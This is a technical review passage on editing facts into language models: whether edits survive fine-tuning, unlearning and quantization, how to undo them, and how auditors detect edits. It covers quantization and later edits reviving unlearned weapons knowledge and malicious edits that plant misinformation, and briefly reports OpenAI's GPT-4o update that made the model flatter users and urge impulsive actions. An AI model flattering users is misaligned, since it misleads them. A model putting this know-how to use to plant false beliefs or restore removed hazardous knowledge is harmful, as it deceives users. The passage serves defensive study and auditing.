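Fine-tuning often harmed AlphaEdit's edits more than MEMIT's. After 10,000 edits to Llama 2, fine-tuning with LoRA reduced AlphaEdit's success from 84.3 to 46.0 percent and left MEMIT's unchanged at 48.6 percent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite AlphaEdit's changes without penalty because AlphaEdit confines them to little-used directions, which barely affect the model's answers on the training data.

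They did not test this explanation, for example by measuring how much of the fine-tuning change lies in those directions, or by blocking that part and checking whether the edits survived. The argument also has a gap, because plain gradient descent changes a matrix only along the directions of the keys in the training text and would leave any unused direction alone. Fine-tuning might still damage the edits in other ways. A LoRA adapter starts from random numbers that point in all directions, and changes in earlier layers alter the keys of the edited facts.

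AlphaEdit's edits survived fine-tuning in some settings. With 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, its success rate was 98.9 percent before LoRA fine-tuning and 99.2 percent after it, while MEMIT's fell by 4.8 percentage points. Fine-tuning with DoRA lowered AlphaEdit's rate to 82.0 percent.

Cheng and colleagues offer a broader explanation for the loss of edits, based on the models' internal vectors for 80 prompts. Fine-tuning moved these vectors much further than editing did, and in a nearly unrelated direction, so it may overwhelm the edits. But only half of the prompts were about edited facts, and the rest came from the fine-tuning tasks. When the two halves were plotted separately for GPT-J, the fine-tuned models were distinct from the others on the task prompts but not on the prompts about edited facts, where they would have to differ for this explanation to hold.

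### Edits that start to work later

A few edits worked only after fine-tuning. One, from CounterFact, was meant to make the model give Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as "English". The edited model answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" afterward. Cheng and colleagues suggest that other edits in the batch had suppressed "English" while promoting another language, and that fine-tuning erased those edits.

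Word frequency could also explain this case. The edits that survived fine-tuning tended to have common words as their targets, such as "English" and "piano", so fine-tuning may favour common answers regardless of the other edits. Leaving the edits suspected of competing out of the batch would show which explanation is right.

After Cheng and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J with MEMIT and fine-tuned the model with LoRA, 22.4 percent of the successful edits had failed, but the success rate had fallen by only 4.8 points. They also use these late successes to explain the difference. Late successes can't account for it, because the success rate was 99.1 percent before fine-tuning, which left fewer than 1 percent of the edits to start working.

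### Edited facts and pretrained facts

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget what it learned in pretraining. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) compared how well GPT-2 XL retained 50 edited CounterFact facts and 100 true facts that it already answered confidently. They edited the model with ROME, MEMIT, single-layer fine-tuning, or MALMEN, which trains an editor network as MEND does. Then they fine-tuned it on web text, other CounterFact facts, film reviews or instructions, after removing passages that shared keywords with the tested facts.

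About 80 percent of the pretrained facts were still correct after editing, and that share hardly changed during any of the four kinds of fine-tuning. The edited facts were all correct at first, but after fine-tuning the share still correct was generally lower than for pretrained facts. ROME's edits lasted worst when the training data was web text, film reviews or instructions, and best when it was other CounterFact facts. MALMEN's edits lasted about as well as pretrained facts, except when the training data was other CounterFact facts. Instruction training on Llama 3 gave similar results overall.

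High confidence did not protect the edits. ROME raised the probability of the new answer above 99 percent, compared with about 60 percent for the correct answers to pretrained facts. Wen and Zhang think pretrained facts last longer because they appeared in many different phrasings during training and are spread over many layers. But the test compared false edits with true pretrained facts, and related facts elsewhere in the model may support a true answer and undermine a false one. A fairer comparison would edit in true facts that the model lacked.

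If edits are stored in a few layers, freezing those layers during fine-tuning should protect them. Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, then fine-tuned only the layers above a chosen point. More edits survived when that point was higher, and when only the layers after the 40th could change, edits lasted as well as pretrained facts. In a second test, they edited layer 10 and fine-tuned five consecutive layers, which damaged the edit most when the five were centred on layer 10.

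Freezing the edited layers makes the model learn the new task more slowly and leaves it less room to adapt. It also would not work if every layer contained edits.

On Llama 2, by contrast, Cheng and colleagues froze the edited layers and fine-tuned all the others, and the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits still fell from 100 to 60.3 percent. The fine-tuned layers included those below the edits, which affect the edits' keys. In Wen and Zhang's best case, everything below the edit stayed fixed as well.

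Cheng and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning only the edited layers removes more edits than fine-tuning the whole model, reporting edit success rates of 57.8 percent after the former and 90.6 percent after the latter. The 90.6 percent figure is doubtful because it matches their DoRA result for GPT-2 XL to two decimal places, while their main results for Llama 2 range from 48.6 to 56.9 percent. If the Llama 2 results are used instead, fine-tuning the whole model removes at least as many edits as fine-tuning only the edited layers.

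### Editing, unlearning and compressing in different orders

In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of how editing, unlearning and compression affect one another. They tried 417 combinations, mostly on Llama 3, and averaged the editing scores over ten batches of 50 ZsRE edits. For each pair of steps, they measured "order sensitivity", the difference in results between the two possible orders.

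The table gives the success rate of MEMIT's edits, in percent, once both steps are complete:

| Other step | MEMIT first | MEMIT second |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning by gradient difference | 53 | 93 |
| Unlearning by RMU | 96 | 97 |
| Pruning 25 percent of weights with Wanda | 70 | 95 |
| Pruning 25 percent of weights with SparseGPT | 87 | 91 |
| Rounding to 4 bits with AWQ | 93 | 92 |
| Rounding to 8 bits with GPTQ | 94 | 95 |
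| Rounding to 4 bits with GPTQ | 84 | 81 |
| Rounding to 3 bits with GPTQ | 35 | 12 |

Gradient difference trains the model to make correct answers about a dangerous topic less likely while preserving its predictions on ordinary text. It erased nearly half of the earlier edits, which were unrelated to the topic. RMU disturbs the model's internal vectors only for text about the topic, and it left the edits almost untouched. This held even when RMU and MEMIT changed the same layers, so the edits' survival did not depend on keeping the two in separate layers.

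Small differences in the table mean little, because MEMIT's edits scored higher after rounding to 8 bits than with no second step, where they scored 89 percent. The large gap for Wanda is also uncertain. Pruning 35 percent of the weights left 85 percent of the edits working, more than milder pruning did, and the gap did not appear on two other models, Mistral and Yi.

In Kolbeinsson and colleagues' tests of all three steps together, edits succeeded more often when editing came first than when it came last, although they advise operators to compress first and edit last. On the base version of Llama 3, editing first with MEMIT gave 99.5 percent success in both orders, and editing last gave 93.0 and 99.2 percent. On the version trained to follow instructions, editing first gave 91.5 and 94.6 percent, and editing last gave 86.0 and 86.7 percent. Compressing first also did not spare the edits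 from compression, because the researchers had to decompress the model to edit it and then compress it again.

A test of general ability would miss most of these losses. Applying MEMIT and Wanda in the two possible orders produced MMLU scores of 58.9 and 59.2 percent, although one order lost a quarter more of the edits.

### What rounding does to a small change

Rounding to N bits replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a step size:

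Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

If the largest weight is 200, the rounding step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose an edit changes a weight from 3 to 9. At 4 bits, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 3.1 and 9.4, so the change survives. Rounding can also enlarge a change that crosses a boundary. At 4 bits, a change from 11 to 14 becomes a change from 0 to 25.

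Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, can reverse unlearning. Models trained to forget news articles or the Harry Potter novels while keeping their other abilities retained on average 21 percent of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83 percent after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. These unlearning methods make tiny changes throughout the model to avoid harming its other abilities, so many weights round to the same values as they would have before unlearning.

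MEMIT writes larger changes into a few layers, which may be why most of its edits survived at 4 bits. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) supports this idea with evidence from unlearning. Its method moved more weights across a 4-bit boundary when it concentrated changes in selected layers than when it spread them over the whole model. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes training an adapter instead, and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights that can change slightly without bringing back the unlearned knowledge.

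*CACHE-UK* (2026) tested several editors on a 3-billion-weight model that was already compressed to 4 bits. Nearly all the edits worked on their own prompts, but the best editor scored only 28 percent on paraphrases, in a single run.

Edits stored outside the model can be rounded with little loss. When Yu and colleagues stored 2,000 separate adapters for Llama 3 at 8 bits instead of 16, the average of success, generality and locality fell from 94 to 93 percent. Fine-tuning the base model is probably more dangerous to a store, because it shifts the vectors used as keys. With a threshold as narrow as SoLA's 0.01, an edit could stop matching the question it was made for. A store that finds edits by their text, as SERAC does, would avoid that problem.

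### Fine-tuning as a way to withdraw an edit

*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that weight edits are hard to revert without the original model. Fine-tuning erases many edits, but an operator can't rely on it to remove an unwanted one because they can't choose which edits disappear. In the prime minister example, fine-tuning on customer service conversations might erase the edit that corrected the museum's hours and keep the one that made Streeting prime minister. On GPT-J, full fine-tuning would probably leave both edits in place.

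When an edit is erased, the model also rarely returns to its original answer. Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, which raised Apple's probability to 99.2 percent. After two rounds of fine-tuning on web text, the most probable answer was Intel, followed by Nokia and Google. Microsoft, the correct answer and the model's original one, was not among the top three. Cheng and colleagues saw the same effect when an edit changed a model's answer for where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London. An operator who checked only that the model no longer answered "Philadelphia" would count this as a successful removal.

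The CounterFact scores for Llama 2 also show that fine-tuning does not restore the unedited model. Before any edits, Llama 2 gave the edit's new object a higher probability than the original one in 20 percent of cases. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits followed by full fine-tuning, it did so in 48.6 percent.

Later changes can also bring back knowledge that an operator has removed. In Kolbeinsson and colleagues' experiments, the unlearning method gradient difference lowered Llama 3's accuracy on questions about biological and cyber weapons from 58 to 26 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Fifty unrelated ZsRE edits then raised it to 54 percent when made with LoRA, but only to 28 percent when made with MEMIT.

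Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, found a weaker form of this when removing one concept after another from small models. In the smallest model, later removals lowered the loss on an erased concept from 8.9 to 4.9, raising its probability from about 0.01 to 0.7 percent. The probability in the intact model was about 95 percent, so most of the knowledge stayed hidden. In one model, the order in which Schessl removed two Paris landmarks also determined whether a third, uninvolved concept survived.

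## Undoing an edit when a record was kept

Fine-tuning is too unpredictable for withdrawing one particular weight edit. To withdraw one reliably, the operator must have saved the earlier weights, the change itself, the old answer, or the key and target used to compute the change. External edits are easier to withdraw because deleting an edit's keys is often enough.

### Restoring an earlier version

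Restoring a saved copy of the weights brings back the earlier model exactly, whatever went wrong since. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model then running ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update that reached all users on Friday 25 April made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

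The update was further training rather than a model edit, but it shows the main drawback of rollback. It combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Restoring the old version withdrew all of them, including any that were harmless. But it also let OpenAI act before it knew which change was responsible.

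Three days after a release, rollback loses few other edits. But if the unwanted edit is the 2,000th of 10,000, rollback also removes the 8,000 good edits that came after it.

The operator can recover the later edits by restoring the weights from just before the unwanted edit, then replaying each later one in order. For a sequential editor, this is exact removal by definition, provided the edits are repeatable. ROME, for example, averages each key over random openings, so the operator has to keep those openings or the random seed that produced them.

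Replaying edits is slow. AlphaEdit took about 6.5 seconds per edit in Liu and colleagues' timing test, so replaying 8,000 edits at that pace would take more than 14 hours. Saving versions more often barely helps, because the operator still has to repeat every edit made after the unwanted one.

### Subtracting the stored change

A quicker method is to store the weight change from each edit and subtract it later. In the example with two overlapping keys, the first edit added (1, 0) to the weights and the second added (−0.96, −1.28), which gave (0.04, −1.28). Subtracting the second change restores exactly (1, 0), the weights before the second edit.

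Subtracting the first change leaves (−0.96, −1.28), but the second edit alone would have produced (−0.6, −0.8). The layer now returns −1.6 for the second key instead of −1. The first edit had raised the output for that key to 0.6, so the second edit had to lower it by 1.6, which is 0.6 more than is needed without the first edit.

In general, subtracting an edit shifts the output for any other key by the edit's original gap times the overlap between the two keys. This shift undoes the disturbance that the edit caused to facts the model held before it, but it also disturbs later edits, because the editor computed them with the unwanted edit in place.

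Most overlaps are close to zero, so subtracting the Streeting change would probably leave the museum's hours intact. But edits about the same subject interfere with each other, so the operator has to subtract the Streeting change before writing the Burnham edit. ROME's three edits moved the layer's output from the base value to Starmer, then to Streeting, then to Burnham. If the operator subtracts the Streeting change after writing the Burnham edit, the layer returns the Burnham value minus the Streeting value plus the Starmer value, which stands for none of the three.

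An operator who has kept the keys of the later edits can correct the subtraction. Each later edit cancels the part of the earlier change that lies along its key. In the example, the second edit left only (0.64, −0.48) of the original (1, 0), and subtracting this remainder from (0.04, −1.28) gives the right answer, (−0.6, −0.8). For a long series, the operator can start with the stored change D, replace it with D − (Dk)kᵀ / (kᵀk) for each later key k in turn, and then subtract the result. This works for the simple rank-one formula if the later edits would have had the same keys and targets without the unwanted edit.

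### A cache and a knowledge graph

OneEdit, the 2024 system by Zhang and colleagues, subtracts plain stored changes but avoids the problem with repeated edits to the same fact. It keeps a knowledge graph, a database of triples, beside the model. A small language model first translates a request such as "Change the President of the USA to Biden" into a triple, and the software then looks for triples with the same subject and relation:

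1. If the graph already contains the requested triple, the software leaves the model alone.
2. If the graph has no object for this subject and relation, the software edits the model, adds the triple and stores the weight change in a cache.
3. If the graph contains a different object, the software subtracts the cached change for that object and then makes the new edit.

For relations that work in both directions, such as marriage, the software also adds the reverse triple. This lets it detect that a new husband for Marie conflicts with an earlier edit about Jacques's wife, the kind of conflict that ROME and MEMIT left unresolved. It also edits related facts from the graph into the model, eight in the main tests. One request can therefore lead to many edits, all of which have to be undone to withdraw it.

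Under the third rule, OneEdit would subtract the Starmer change before writing the Streeting edit, so subtracting the Streeting change later would restore the base model's answer, Rishi Sunak. To get Starmer back, the operator would have to add the cached Starmer change again. Zhang and colleagues suggest this kind of reuse for a president who returns to office.

Their tests simulate several users who give different answers to the same question, one after another. The results for GPT-J, in percent, were as follows:

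| Method | Success, two users | Locality, two users | Success, three users | Locality, three users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7 | 4.0 | 98.8 | 0.6 |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 42.1 | 98.7 | 32.8 |
| OneEdit with MEMIT | 83.3 | 98.9 | 83.2 | 98.3 |
| GRACE | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| OneEdit with GRACE | 95.2 | 100 | 95.2 | 100 |

Comparing MEMIT with and without OneEdit is fairer than comparing OneEdit with ROME. With OneEdit, locality was far higher, but about one new edit in six failed. Zhang and colleagues attribute OneEdit's errors mainly to mistakes in translating requests into triples and to gaps in the graph. The benefit depends on the model. On Qwen2, with 7 billion weights, MEMIT alone kept a locality of 99.8 percent with two or three users, so there was almost no damage for OneEdit to prevent.

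These tests provide little evidence about removing an old edit from the middle of a long series. If the second user's edit directly follows the first user's, the software is removing the latest edit, and subtraction is exact in that case. The scores also come from the model after the new edit, so they don't show whether the subtraction restored the old answer or left other edits intact.

The reported time savings need the same caution. Zhang and colleagues report savings of 40 percent for two users and 70 percent for three, although their measurements for three users give about 60 percent. They compare the time for one OneEdit edit with that for two or three MEMIT edits, because subtraction takes almost no time. But OneEdit also has to compute an edit for each new answer, so it saves time only when an earlier answer returns and its change is still in the cache.

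### Editing back to the old answer

A counter-edit requires the least information, because the operator only needs to know the old answer. Caddeo and colleagues define a model as reversible to the extent that, after the counter-edit, it behaves like the original on the edited prompt, paraphrases, neighbouring facts and ordinary text.

The table gives their results for GPT-J. The first three columns show how often, in percent, the model preferred the original object after the counter-edit. The last two show average perplexity on ordinary text relative to the unedited model, which would score 1.

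| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Perplexity after edit | Perplexity after counter-edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.9 | 97.9 | 83.9 | 1.0268 | 1.0422 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 98.3 | 83.5 | 1.0003 | 1.0004 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 1.0425 | 1.0995 |

MEMIT came closest to restoring the original model. Its score on neighbours was near the 83.0 percent that Meng and colleagues measured before editing, and its effect on ordinary text was tiny. With all three methods, however, the counter-edit moved perplexity further from the original, as one would expect from a second change on top of the first.

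The high scores on the edited prompt and its paraphrases don't prove that the model returned to its original state either. An unedited model is usually less certain, as Llama 2's CounterFact scores before editing showed. A counter-edit that puts the old answer back may make the model more certain of it than it was originally. Caddeo and colleagues' significance tests compare the reverted model with the edited one, so they don't show how close the reverted model is to the original.

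ROME also broke both GPT-J and GPT-2 XL on the same four facts out of 1,000, and the counter-edit repaired neither model. The prompts began "Chicago is a twin city of", "Arthur is located in", "Moscow is a twin city of" and "Bay, which is located in". For Arthur, perplexity averaged over the two models rose from about 28,000 after the edit to 17.8 million after the counter-edit. For Chicago, it fell from 1.38 million to 75,000, which still left the models useless. Restoring the saved weights would have repaired both models in every case.

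Caddeo and colleagues suspect that geographic facts are fragile because many of them involve the same places. The fault in ROME's published code is a more likely cause, because all four prompts start with a one-word subject. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in edits that made the denominator almost zero.

The study covers only single cycles of one editing operation and its reversal, but an operator usually has other edits to protect. A baseline in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) is closer to that situation. Jiang, Chen and colleagues made 100 edits, used AlphaEdit to edit 50 of them back, and checked the other 50. The table shows how often, in percent, Llama 3's most probable next token matched the base model's for the reversed facts and the edited model's for the rest.

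| Original editor | CounterFact, reversed | CounterFact, remaining | ZsRE, reversed | ZsRE, remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 76 | 91 | 61 | 86 |
| MEMIT | 59 | 77 | 38 | 47 |
| AlphaEdit | 51 | 79 | 40 | 46 |

The scores for reversed facts probably understate what an operator with good records could achieve. Jiang and colleagues assumed the original model was gone, so they used an approximation of it to supply the old answers. For CounterFact facts edited with AlphaEdit, this approximation agreed with the base model only 51 percent of the time.

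Better records might not prevent the damage to the remaining edits. In the worst case, 50 counter-edits changed the model's answers on more than half of the facts they were not meant to affect. Single counter-edits were much safer. On Mistral, 98.0 to 99.8 percent of the other CounterFact edits kept their answers after one reversal. An operator can therefore use a counter-edit to fix an occasional mistake, but reversing many edits this way may damage many of the others.

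### Solving again without the edit

Batch-equivalent editing allows exact removal without replay, because its running sums A and B contain a separate term for every edit. The removal rule below is a new derivation from Liu and colleagues' formulas, not a result from their paper. To withdraw an edit with key k and gap r, the operator computes

A′ = A − kkᵀ

B′ = B − rkᵀ

W′ = W₀ + B′A′⁻¹

A′ and B′ are the sums the operator would have if they had never made the edit, so W′ is the batch solution for all the other edits.

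In the two-key example, let the penalty λC be the identity matrix. After both edits, A has the rows (2.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64), B is (0.4, −0.8), and the weights are about (0.29, −0.57). Removing the first edit's terms leaves A′ with the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64), and B′ = (−0.6, −0.8). Solving gives W′ = (−0.3, −0.4), the same weights the second edit gives on its own. Because of the penalty, that edit moves the output only to −0.5, halfway to its target. Subtracting the first edit's original change, (0.5, 0), would instead have left weights of about (−0.21, −0.57).

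The same procedure separates edits that share a key. Once the operator removes the Streeting terms from the mixture, the Starmer edit closes 90 percent of its gap, as it did before the mistake.

There is also a direct formula for the new weights:

W′ = W − (r − (W − W₀)k) kᵀA⁻¹ / (1 − kᵀA⁻¹k)

Undoing an edit is fast because it changes the matrix by a single rank-one term. The value kᵀA⁻¹k lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the edit determines its own output. If the edit's key is very unusual, this value is close to 1, so the denominator, 1 − kᵀA⁻¹k, is close to 0 and dividing by it magnifies rounding errors.

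Solving again from the sums is safer and still quick. Liu and colleagues report that inverting the matrices for five layers of Llama 3 takes about three seconds. The operator can subtract the terms of a thousand unwanted edits and then solve once, without running the language model. This avoids replaying thousands of later edits, which would take hours.

### When the removal is exact

Exact removal requires the same conditions as batch-equivalent editing. The editor must take all keys and target values from the base model and treat the layers independently. Otherwise, the stored terms of later edits reflect the unwanted edit, and removing only the unwanted edit's terms leaves that influence in place. The operator must also keep C and λ unchanged, because changing the penalty changes every edit's contribution.

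Rounding is the remaining obstacle. Liu and colleagues measured rounding errors only while adding edits, and removing edits could introduce more. Subtracting a term also leaves a small residue if the stored key is less precise than the one used to compute A. The operator can avoid this by rebuilding both sums from the stored keys and gaps of the edits being kept.

AlphaEdit also keeps a running sum of kkᵀ, but its targets come from the current model, so this rule does not give exact removal. To undo an AlphaEdit edit completely, an operator has to subtract its weight change and also remove its key from the sum. Otherwise, the editor continues to protect an edit that no longer exists. For example, if the operator subtracts the changes for Starmer and Streeting but leaves both keys in the sum, the Burnham edit, with an E of 9, would close only 32 percent of its gap instead of 90 percent.

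### Memories that are sums of recorded terms

Some researchers avoid the difficulty by building a memory in which no edit depends on any other. A correlation matrix memory is the sum of one term for each association, the association's value multiplied by its key. In the two-key example, the sum is (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8), which is B without the correction by A⁻¹. Removing the first term leaves exactly (−0.6, −0.8), regardless of the order of the edits.

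The drawback is that the memory doesn't correct for overlap between keys. With both terms present, it returns 0.4 for the first key instead of 1, and −0.4 for the second instead of −1. This noise, called crosstalk, grows with the number of associations.

Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *TANSAR*, attach such a memory to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. The system keeps a register of every term, a graph that links related facts, and a list of rules. When an edit replaces an older fact, the old term stays in the memory and a new rule declares it invalid. To delete the edit, the software

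1. subtracts the edit's term from the memory,
2. removes the edit from the register, the search index and the graph,
3. updates the links that led to it, and
4. deletes the rules that came with it, which makes the older fact valid again.

With 20,000 associations in memory, a deletion took 16.3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Deleting a term changes the outputs for other keys in proportion to their overlap with it, but this only removes noise that the term had added. In a test with 1,024 associations and 50 deletions for each of three kinds of keys, the typical output changed by 1.2 to 1.8 percent. The output for the closest neighbour changed by 8 to 18 percent on average, and every remaining key still retrieved the same value.

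Crosstalk makes the plain sum unusable at a larger scale. Abdulla and colleagues stored about 3,000 facts and 450 edits from an artificial knowledge graph in a memory with 1,024 dimensions, then asked questions that required two to four steps. Reading the whole sum gave the right answer only 1.3 percent of the time. TANSAR reached 99.5 percent by selecting a valid chain of facts from its records, then reading only the terms for those facts.

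Much of this success comes from keeping good records. Without the rules, 25.1 percent of TANSAR's answers relied on a fact that an edit had replaced; with them, 0.5 percent did. A different kind of memory that stores every item separately answered every question correctly once the researchers had deleted the outdated facts. These controlled tests used simulated queries, so they don't show how well the system would steer a real language model.

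TANSAR's deletion rule restores the earlier state if nobody has edited the same fact since. Suppose instead that the Streeting edit marks the Starmer fact invalid, and the Burnham edit then marks the Streeting fact invalid. Deleting the Streeting edit subtracts it exactly, but this also removes the rule against Starmer, so the memory incorrectly holds both Starmer and Burnham as valid prime ministers.

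*Towards Version-aware Operations and Transaction Memories for Multi-layer MeMo* (Li, 2026) addresses such dependencies. MeMo is a language model design that uses several layers of correlation matrix memories and has memorising and forgetting as basic operations. Because it predicts one token at a time, even a small correction takes several operations. To change "Pluto is a planet" to "Pluto is a dwarf planet", the software has to forget "planet" after "Pluto is a", memorise "dwarf" in its place, and memorise "planet" after "Pluto is a dwarf".

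Li groups such operations into a transaction, an ordered list that the software carries out as a unit. The software can undo the transaction by going through the list backwards, forgetting what it had memorised and memorising what it had forgotten. This is safe if the transaction is the most recent one or if no other transaction depends on it.

Reversing a transaction fails in the prime minister's case. The Streeting transaction forgets Starmer and memorises Streeting, and the Burnham transaction forgets Streeting and memorises Burnham. Reversing the Streeting transaction after both have run would forget Streeting a second time and memorise Starmer again, leaving the memory with Starmer plus Burnham minus Streeting, the same meaningless mixture that subtraction produces with ROME.

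For dependent transactions, Li proposes replaying an exact log up to the chosen version. Another option is to store facts under version labels and change which version counts as current. This keeps everything in the memory, and the model could still answer questions about earlier versions. The paper presents a design and an evaluation plan but reports no experiments.

### How much to store for each edit

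The edited matrix in each layer of Llama 3 has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or 58.7 million weights. A rank-one change to it needs only two vectors, with 4,096 and 14,336 numbers. The sizes below are for one layer at 16 bits per number:

| Record | One edit | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Full difference between the matrices | 117 MB | 1.17 TB |
| Earlier matrix and full difference, as in OneEdit | 235 MB | 2.35 TB |
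| Rank-one change as two vectors | 37 KB | 369 MB |
| Key and gap for exact removal | 37 KB | 369 MB |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit usually edit five layers of Llama 3, which multiplies these figures by five. For 10,000 edits to five layers, the format Zhang and colleagues use would take up almost 12 TB. Storing two vectors per layer for each edit would hold the same information in less than 2 GB. Zhang and colleagues call the memory for stored changes negligible next to the 30 GB that editing itself requires, which is reasonable for a few edits but not for 10,000 in their format.

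The compact format works whenever the editor makes one edit at a time with a rank-one formula. A batch of 100 edits needs up to 100 pairs of vectors per layer, and subtracting one edit's pair does not remove that edit exactly, because the editor computes all the pairs together. Fine-tuning can change the whole matrix in ways that a few vectors can't capture, so the operator has to store the full difference between the old and new weights.

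Exact removal requires storing a key and a gap for each edit, which together contain as many numbers as the two vectors of a rank-one change. It also requires the fixed 1.2 GB per layer for the original weights and the sums A and B. Storing the keys and gaps at 32 bits as well doubles their size to 74 KB per edit, but avoids the residue that less precise keys leave.

Rounding can also cause errors when an operator undoes an edit by plain subtraction. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0078 apart just above 1 and about 0.0039 apart just below it. If an edit adds 0.003 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1. Subtracting 0.003 later gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.996, so undoing the edit changes a weight that the edit had left unchanged. The operator can prevent such errors by keeping the original weights and all changes at 32 bits, and rounding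 only the deployed copy.

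## Finding and undoing edits that nobody recorded

Undoing an edit with a counter-edit requires the old answer, and undoing it by subtraction requires the stored change. A company that takes over an edited model from a supplier may have neither, because it receives only the current weights, without the base model or an edit log. It may not even know that anybody edited the model.

The company should first look for the base model, since many models are free to download. Li, Song and colleagues point out in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024) that comparing the two sets of weights then makes it trivial to tell whether anybody edited the model. The difference D between an edited matrix and the original also helps identify the edited facts. For a subject with key k, Dk is the total change the edits made to the layer's output, and it should be small for most unedited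 subjects because keys rarely overlap much. The comparison is far less useful if somebody also fine-tuned the model, since fine-tuning can change every weight.

Without the base model, the company has to look for traces of editing in the model itself.

### Telling edited facts from unedited ones

One such trace is unusual confidence, which Wen and Zhang observed in ROME's edits. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on this kind of evidence. They edited 1,000 facts with each of four editors and kept the edits that also worked on a paraphrase. For each fact, they gave the model the paraphrase and recorded the last layer's vector at the last token and the 1,000 highest next-word probabilities.

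The classifier, AdaBoost, combines the votes of many small decision trees, each trained with more weight on the examples that earlier trees got wrong. Its training set contained only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The table gives its F1 score as a percentage. F1 combines the share of flagged facts that were edits with the share of edits that the classifier flagged.

| Editor | GPT-J, ZsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
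|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| None (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

As a control, the researchers used the same facts but took the measurements from the unedited model. The classifier then did no better than chance, so it had learned to recognise edits and not some other difference between the two groups of facts.

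MEND's edits are harder to detect because MEND also makes the model more confident about facts that nobody edited. On GPT-2 XL and CounterFact, adding the vector to the probabilities apparently made the classifier worse at detecting MEND's edits, as its F1 score was 73.0 with the probabilities alone and 53.6 with both.

An auditor can create training examples by editing a related model. A classifier trained on ROME edits to GPT-2 XL scored 95 percent on edits to a version of the model trained to follow instructions, almost as high as on GPT-2 XL. Classifiers trained on ROME edits from one dataset, ZsRE or CounterFact, scored between 82.7 and 90.8 percent on edits from the other. For MALMEN, however, a classifier trained on ZsRE edits scored only 25.9 percent on CounterFact edits to GPT-J and 6.8 percent on CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL.

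False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than you would expect from these scores, because edits are usually rare. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 facts, 100 of which have been edited, with a classifier that catches 90 percent of edits and wrongly flags 9 percent of unedited facts. These are roughly the rates for ROME on GPT-J and CounterFact. The classifier flags 90 edited facts and 891 unedited ones, so about ten out of eleven alarms are false.

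The auditor also needs a list of facts to check. An auditor who thinks to ask the model who the UK prime minister is will see the answer "Wes Streeting" and know it is wrong without a classifier. An edit to the museum's opening hours is harder to find, because an auditor is unlikely to have them on the list.

### Sorting edits by type

Li and colleagues tried to identify what kind of edit somebody had made, as well as whether a fact had changed. They call this task knowledge editing type identification (KETI). Their dataset has 275 unedited items and 1,157 edits, which are either ordinary factual updates or one of four harmful types (misinformation, offensive content, bias and misleading advice about behaviour). They applied the edits to four models using three methods (GRACE, UnKE and fine-tuning a single layer), then trained eight classifiers to sort the items into six classes.

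Five of the classifiers use the model's internal vectors. One of the other three uses only the question and the answer. The remaining two also use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which some companies provide for models whose weights are secret. The average F1 score was 74.5 percent, and even the best classifier was wrong in 13.8 percent of cases.

A classifier trained on one editor's edits often worked on another's, keeping more than 60 percent of its original performance in 111 of 144 comparisons. This is encouraging for an auditor who does not know which editor somebody used.

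The classifiers may be detecting topics rather than edits. The factual updates came from ZsRE and the harmful edits mostly from a collection of harmful text, so a classifier could often separate them by topic. Unedited items, which covered the same topics as the edits, were the hardest class to recognise. The scores also hardly depended on how many edits had worked. Li and colleagues conclude that even failed edits leave traces, but a classifier that sorted by topic would produce the same result.

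KETI has the same practical limit as the simpler classifier, because the auditor must already have a list of questions to ask.

### Recovering the new answer from the weights

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, developed a method that needs no list. EditScope works out an edit's new answer from the edited matrix alone, without the prompt, the subject or the relation:

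1. The auditor makes many copies of one layer's matrix, each with a different known edit.
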